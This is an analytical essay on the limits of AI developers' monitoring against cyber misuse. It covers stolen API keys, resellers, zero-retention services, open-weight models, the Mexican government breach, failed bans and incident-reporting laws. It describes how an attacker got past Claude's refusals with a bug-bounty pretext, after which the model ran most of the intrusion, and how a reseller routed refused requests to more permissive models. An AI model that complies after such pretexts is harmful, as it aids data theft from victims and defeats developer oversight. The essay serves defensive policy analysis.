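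Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involved. Google also said the attack was not autonomous from beginning to end, but Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* omits this qualification.

Google is well placed to make such discoveries because its firm Mandiant also gives it information from the victims' side. Anthropic gets most such information from partners or from victims who choose to share it.

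In November, Acronis, a security company that doesn't develop any of the leading models, revealed another operation. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that one operator had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and gave them tasks through messaging apps. The activity involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and the collection of telephone data in Mexico. Like the 2025 extortionist, the operator kept reusable instructions to carry methods from one campaign to the next, but no single developer would have received all the requests.

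## What can developer monitoring not see, and what can it promise?

A developer can hardly guarantee, based on tests before release, that a coding agent cannot be used for break-ins, because defenders need the same skills from it. The developer can instead offer to monitor how people use the model and stop abusers quickly.

Royal Hansen, the Google vice-president who appeared beside Graham in Congress, wrote in *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025) that cybersecurity "has never been a field where perfection is possible" and that containing attackers takes speed and resilience. He also described how Google trains its models on realistic attacks, and didn't propose relying on monitoring alone.

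Monitoring can replace a guarantee only if the developer receives evidence of nearly every serious attack, recognises it, acts before the harm is done, and acts in a way that lasts. Each step depends on the one before, so the chances multiply. If a developer succeeded 80% of the time at each step (an invented figure), it would stop only about 41% of attacks.

### Stolen keys, resellers and zero retention

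Attackers can reduce what the developer learns about them in several ways.

| Route to a model | What the developer still receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen customer key | The whole conversation | The real user's identity |
| A reseller | The conversations of many people, mixed together | A reliable way to tell who sent what |
| A zero-retention service | Each request, while the model processes it | Stored conversations, unless something was flagged |
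| A rival's model | Nothing, unless the rival shares it | That part of the attack |
| An open-weight model on the attacker's own machines | Nothing | The whole attack |

A stolen API key gives criminals free computing power and something to resell, and it helps them hide. According to Anthropic, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one such key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

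GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who spent a month using only stolen keys, tracked 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. He copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors. He also built a search service where anyone could look up people connected with the political movement he opposed.

A monitor that builds a history of each account works less well when an attacker uses a stolen key, because much of the history may come from the customer's own staff. Cancelling the key also interrupts their work.

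Developers can still monitor conversations run on a stolen key. Classifiers can score a request the same way whoever is paying for it, and Anthropic did eventually find the hacktivist. The key's owner may also notice an unexpected bill. But replacing the key isn't always enough. Anthropic describes criminals whose malware stayed on victims' devices and collected new login sessions after the old ones had been reset.

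Resellers cause a different problem, because one account may serve many people. Anthropic found one relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor can easily mix up these customers, and it may fail to connect the requests of one attacker who buys from several resellers.

Some of the people behind the requests don't know they are using Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Conversely, a criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to "Claude" but sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

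Another reseller combined several of these methods. It ran a platform for dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service, routed their traffic through the United States, and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. It later added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Real-time checks still helped, since Anthropic opened its investigation in May 2026 after a classifier blocked a request. But Anthropic wrote that this request would "normally" have gone through the platform, which suggests that it arrived by another route and that the discovery may have depended on one customer's lapse.

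When a user takes a refused request to a rival developer, the first developer knows about the refusal but not what happened next. Tips between companies, like the one OpenAI gave Anthropic about a banned user, can partly make up for this.

### Models with no developer watching

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, its developer has no conversations to monitor and no accounts to ban, and the user can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

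The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer tests were simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. On this test GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

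Opus 4.5 came out about two months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Unless Opus 4.5 was worse at hacking than earlier Claude models, by June 2026 a similar group could have downloaded a model about as capable as the one used in the espionage campaign. The group would still have needed a framework and computers able to run the model, but it would not have needed an account that a developer could monitor.

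AISI considers its evidence from the long tests weaker because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. On the other hand, AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper, with a long test run costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable Claude models.

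The gap may be wider among the most capable models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the offensive work.

Attackers still go to a lot of trouble to use closed models. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, switched to its victims' AI keys whenever it found them and tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. This is good evidence that monitored models offer something attackers can't easily get elsewhere. But for any level of hacking skill, that advantage lasts only until an open model reaches that level.

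### The Mexican case

In February 2026 the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

According to Gambit's later technical report, as covered in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the campaign reached nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attackers wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity.

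Gambit's researchers were looking for traces that hackers had left in public when they came across material that included long conversations with Claude. An outsider could therefore read, without using Anthropic's logs, the kind of evidence that normally only the developer has.

Anthropic told the press that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests that Gambit's report prompted the bans, but it is unclear from the statement whether Anthropic's own systems had flagged the activity earlier. If they hadn't, Anthropic missed the campaign for up to two and a half months.

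Claude warned the attacker about malicious intent early on. When the attacker claimed to be looking for flaws in return for a reward, Claude called instructions to delete logs "red flags". The attacker then changed approach and Claude complied, although it still refused some requests. Gambit found that getting past Claude's guardrails took 40 minutes.

A human review of those first refusals might have ended the campaign in December. But honest security workers get refused too, so investigating every refusal would produce many false leads. Deleting logs was a stronger clue than most, because a legitimate tester normally has to document the work.

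OpenAI also confirmed that it had banned accounts used by the attacker, and said its tools had refused the requests that violated its policies. This is hard to reconcile with Gambit's finding that the attacker used an OpenAI model to turn stolen material from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. Perhaps OpenAI meant only openly malicious requests, and the analysis of stolen files looked like ordinary data processing.

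Gambit had an interest in the publicity, since it announced $61 million in funding at the same time. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied being breached. The accounts also disagree about how many attackers there were. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group.

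Even so, the Mexican case has better outside support than either campaign of 2025. Check Point Research contrasts the forensic record recovered in the Mexican case with the espionage case, which came to light only through Anthropic's monitoring. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) lists the breach as an actual AI incident despite the denials, but it relies on the report and expert analysis, so it isn't separate confirmation.

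Other outsiders have found AI-assisted campaigns. Acronis uncovered the operator who used more than ten models, and Amazon researchers reported, according to Claims Journal, that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices. It's unclear from either account whether the models' developers had already noticed. The cyber chapter of Anthropic's September report doesn't include the Mexican case, one of the largest known thefts carried out with Claude, although the chapter covers the same months.

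### Acting in time

The two 2025 campaigns did serious harm before Anthropic understood them. Faster attacks leave even less time to investigate. GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, less than half the time Anthropic spent investigating GTG-1002 after first detecting it.

Monitoring has a better chance against slower harms. Anthropic says it stopped several influence operations before they had built an audience, and that most of the content it found had attracted little or no genuine engagement. Propagandists need time to win followers, whereas a database is stolen as soon as it has been copied. Against hackers, monitoring is therefore better at cutting short months of spying than at preventing the first theft.

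### Bans that did not hold

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the reseller that had used zero retention, and worked with partners to take down its relay network. The operator was back within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements.

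The operator used Claude to write much of the code that sent refused requests to more permissive models. In the conversation, this code looked like a fix for a model that refused too much.

Large organisations can prepare for bans. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities for their own models. When Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. This wasn't a hacking campaign, but an espionage group with enough money could do the same.

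In its chapter on weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to the actor, and says this "shut down the whole operation". That claim may be too strong, because one weapons group had already built simulation software that didn't depend on Claude.

A ban can be worthwhile even if the attacker returns, because setting up new accounts takes money and time. Anthropic noticed the reseller's return, so its monitoring still worked even though the ban hadn't lasted. Anthropic now tries to attribute fraudulent networks to an organisation instead of banning their accounts one by one, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Those measures should make returning harder, but Anthropic hasn't published how many banned users come back.

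### Why published cases give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of abusers a developer catches divided by the number who exist. Anthropic can count the abusers it catches, but its records don't identify the ones it never notices.

The study of 832 banned accounts doesn't show what share of abusers Anthropic caught. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling them "just a subset" of the accounts it banned in that period, so the total caught was higher. Even if 832 were the total, the study would look the same whether they were 90% of about 924 abusers or 10% of 8,320. A rise in bans wouldn't reveal the share either, since it could come from better detection or more misuse.

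### Tests that could measure detection

A developer could hire testers to run simulated attacks through ordinary accounts, against networks the testers own, without telling the monitoring team which accounts they were using. The test's organisers would know how many attacks were run, so they could calculate what share the team detected and how long each detection took.

If the developer detected 18 of 20 planted operations, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than 5% of such operations, it would have to detect about 60 in a row.

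Those figures would apply only to attacks like the planted ones. Real attackers may use methods the testers didn't think of, so the testers would have to vary their attacks and include some that use stolen keys, several accounts and zero-retention services. The developer would also have to stop its staff from learning the testers' habits.

Outside auditors could check the conversations that nobody flagged, but a simple random sample would tell them very little. With the invented figures used earlier for false alarms, 100 malicious sessions among 10 million, a sample of 10,000 sessions would contain 0.1 malicious ones on average. Auditors would learn more by sampling mostly conversations that scored just below the alarm threshold, then adjusting their estimate to account for that selection. They would still be reading the private work of many innocent customers, and a convincing cover story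 could fool them too.

Victim reports are the most realistic source because they start from attacks that happened. Investigators who find signs of an AI model in a break-in could ask the model's developer whether it had already flagged the accounts. If they identified 40 campaigns that used Claude, and Anthropic had independently caught 10 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of 25%. If Anthropic had caught 50 campaigns in all, the estimated total would be 50 divided by 0.25, or 200.

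This calculation assumes that victims and developers find campaigns independently. Careless attackers are probably easier for both to find, which would make 25% too high. Investigators also need to know that an attacker used Claude, but most attackers don't leave their conversations where a security firm can read them. The Mexican case could count as one entry in such a study if Anthropic disclosed whether it had noticed anything before Gambit did.

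### What the law requires developers to report

A legal duty to report could help produce this evidence. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, when Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign but not yet disclosed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law is the first in any American state aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models.

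California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in its summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, that developers have 15 days to report, whereas an earlier bill that the governor vetoed would have given them 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers who don't comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

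The duty probably wouldn't have covered either campaign of 2025, even if it had been in force. The Act generally covers harm through misuse only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Neither campaign is known to have done that much harm, and people directed both. So a developer could discover a serious data theft without having to report it under this part of the law.

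New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but only for incidents that the law covers.

The EU's rules are broader. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include serious harm to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Stealing patient records from European hospitals might qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. It is still unclear how far this covers a user who uses a model to attack someone else.

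Under existing EU law, an organisation that loses personal data must normally tell its data-protection regulator within 72 hours. But it may not know that the thief used an AI model, so its report wouldn't show which developer to ask.

The incident-reporting duties in SB 53 and the AI Act require developers to notify authorities, but not to warn every victim, publish indicators of compromise or inform competitors. Anthropic did some of this voluntarily in 2025. Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) reports that Graham asked Congress for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for companies to share new threats with the government, and for ways to share them with each other.

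Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risks. The limit is more basic for ordinary cyber misuse, much of which falls below the threshold for required disclosure.

### Monitor, restrict or verify

People who favour relying on monitoring and fast response can point out that defenders keep a useful tool and the developer learns about new kinds of abuse that it couldn't have tested for. The developer can also warn victims who would otherwise not know they had been attacked. But someone usually has to be attacked first, and an attacker who needs only a few hours may finish before the developer can stop them.

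Developers can prevent that first attack by restricting dangerous abilities at release, either by blocking certain work or by limiting who gets the model. There is some evidence that this works, at least for the restricted model. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up after the safeguards weakened its results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. AISI's estimate suggests that withholding an ability gives defenders several months to prepare rather than permanent protection. During those months, the model also refuses more of the defenders' own requests.

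Anthropic has moved towards combining both with identity checks through its Cyber Verification Program. These checks can also make it harder for banned users to return. In its discussion of dual-use science, Anthropic argues that a classifier alone can't both permit beneficial work and prevent harm, and that developers also need to verify users and retain data.

Restrictions and monitoring together stop more attackers than monitoring alone, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 attackers try to use a model, and monitoring stops half of those who get started before they do serious harm. With monitoring alone, 50 succeed. If restrictions turn away 70 of the 100, monitoring stops half of the remaining 30, and 15 succeed. But if 40 of those turned away switch to an open model and half of them succeed there, the total rises to 35. The result depends heavily on how many attackers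 find a good substitute.

Identity checks may not stop someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner may have passed them. Anthropic requires organisations with verified access to replace their keys at least every seven days. That rule would have cut three weeks of use to one at most, unless the thieves could also steal the new key. Identity checks also take time and exclude some honest people, such as independent testers.

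Combining restrictions with monitoring is still the strongest of the three options, because restrictions can stop attacks that are too fast for monitoring, which can in turn find people who get past the restrictions. But the combination isn't a guarantee that a developer can give at release. A developer could more credibly promise to run planted tests, publish the share it detects and how long detection takes, and warn identifiable victims within a fixed time. Outsiders could check whether the developer had kept these promises, though the promises would cover only models it still controls.
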